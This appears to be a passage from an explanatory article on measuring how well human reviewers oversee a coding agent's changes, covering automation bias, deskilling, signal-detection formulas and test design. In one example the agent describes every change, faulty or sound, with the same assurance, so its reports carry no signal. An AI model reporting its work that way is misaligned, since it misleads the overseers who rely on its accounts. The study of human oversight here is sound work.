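The size of the shortfall also depends on the quality of the aid. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People used the worst aid almost ideally, since it deserved little attention, and the shortfall grew as the aids improved. A company that upgrades its scanner may therefore see a larger shortfall even if its reviewers treat the new scanner just as they treated the old one. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching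 task* (2024) found that people also made poor use of an aid when they compared faces, so the problem extends beyond tasks with coloured dots.

The formula also assumes that the evidence follows bell curves with equal spread and that the cases are equally difficult with and without the aid. The aid has to give a graded score, because a pass or fail leaves out information that people could have used. The evaluator should apply the formula only to changes that reviewers checked, since A would show a shortfall just from skipping half of the changes. An aided score can also exceed the prediction, for example if a scanner points to a suspicious line and the reviewer then understands it better than either would alone.

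The check may miss reviewer B. The coding agent describes every change with the same assurance, so its description doesn't help distinguish faulty changes from sound ones, and its own d' is zero. The formula therefore predicts that B's d' will be the same with and without the description, which may well be true. For example, B might object to 16 of 20 faulty changes and 18 of 180 sound ones without the description, but only 8 faulty changes and 2 sound ones with it. B's d' would barely change, from about 2.1 to 2.0, but c would rise from 0.2 to 1.3, because B can still tell faulty changes from sound ones but is much less willing to object.

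### Finding comparable cases

Martin analysed X-ray data from experiments that compared radiologists' work with and without AI in three ways. Some radiologists read one set of cases with AI and another set without it. Others read the same cases both ways in separate sessions. A third group read cases without AI, then looked at them again with the AI's predictions. The last method is the simplest, but a second look may help even without AI.

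A code reviewer who has found a fault will probably remember it, so it is safest to use separate cases. Peh and colleagues describe how test designers write interchangeable questions by keeping the features that affect difficulty the same and varying the rest. For example, one code change might fail to clear stored permissions when an administrator withdraws an employee's access, and the matching one might fail to clear them when a contractor's access expires.

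Twins can still differ unexpectedly in difficulty, as the faults planted by Dissanayake and colleagues did. The evaluator should therefore try the pairs on people outside the study first. Half of the reviewers should then get the agent's description with the first twin, and the other half with the second. Any remaining difference in difficulty averages out over the group, though it can still distort one person's result.

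The matched cases and the final unaided test should also contain different changes. Suppose B has a bad day and catches only 12 faults unaided instead of 16. If the company compares that one score with both last year's 16 and the eight that B caught with the agent, B will seem to have lost some skill and to be only half as deferential. Martin avoids a similar problem by leaving each case out of the ability score it is paired with.

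### Order effects

People may do better in the second part of a test because they have practised, or worse because they are tired. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the unaided round always came first, so practice could explain some of the apparent benefit of the AI. In the matched part of the company's study, half the reviewers should start with the agent's descriptions and half should start without them.

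Planted faults create another order effect, because people check more carefully after they find one or learn that they missed one. The extra checking could hide a good deal of automation bias, so reviewers should not see their scores until the study ends.

Reviewers have to take the first unaided test before the agent arrives, so the evaluator can't vary where that test falls in the sequence. Teams without the agent take the same test at the same time, which lets the evaluator account for the effect of practice on scores. But every unaided test also gives reviewers some of the practice that the agent has taken away, so monthly tests might prevent the decline that the company wants to measure.

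### How many cases each person needs

Checking 200 changes at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. Reviewers have to check the agent's changes anyway, but few companies would spend another 50 hours per person on each unaided test.

A shorter test might contain 20 faulty and 20 sound changes, which would take ten hours. But people catch more faults when faults are common. If half of the unaided changes were faulty and only 10% of the agent's were, a reviewer with no automation bias could show B's pattern. The matched cases therefore need the same share of faults with and without the agent's description, even if that share is higher than in normal work. The two unaided tests also need to match each other in their share of faults.

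Twenty faults in each condition can reveal only large effects. If a reviewer were equally good in both conditions, a gap as large as 16 faults caught in one and eight in the other would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The evaluator would need about 80 faulty changes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share caught from 80% to 60%. Most companies will have to combine results from many reviewers, and will be able to diagnose a team more reliably than a person.

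The d'² comparison needs even more data, because squaring magnifies the sampling error. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases for each of the three scores, the shortfall has a standard error of about 2.0, so the 2.8 in the earlier example could easily be due to chance.

Checking is much easier to measure, because the log covers every change, faulty or sound. If A checks 100 of 200 changes, the 95% interval for the share A checks is about 43% to 57%. An evaluator can therefore detect too little checking by A long before there are enough faults to estimate how many A misses.

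### If a company can afford only two measurements

A company may already know that too many faults are getting through, but have the resources for only two measurements. Comparing how many faults people catch with and without the agent would identify deskilling, but it wouldn't distinguish between complacency, automation bias and miscalibrated trust.

Two other pairs of measures work better. A log of checks and reviewers' estimates of the error rate would together identify A and C but not distinguish B from D. Replacing the estimates with an unaided test would identify B and D but leave A and C indistinguishable. The second pair is better because confusing A with C does little harm. The company can tell both of them the true error rate and see from the log who starts to check more. If it confuses B with D, it may spend months retraining someone whose skills are intact, or encourage scepticism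 in someone who can no longer recognise the faults.

This version identifies B only by elimination because nobody has compared matched cases, and the agent's faults may be harder to find than those in the test. It also can't show whether D has lost a skill or never had it, though D needs training either way. Past reviews may help settle that question if they include bugs that D caught or missed before the agent arrived.
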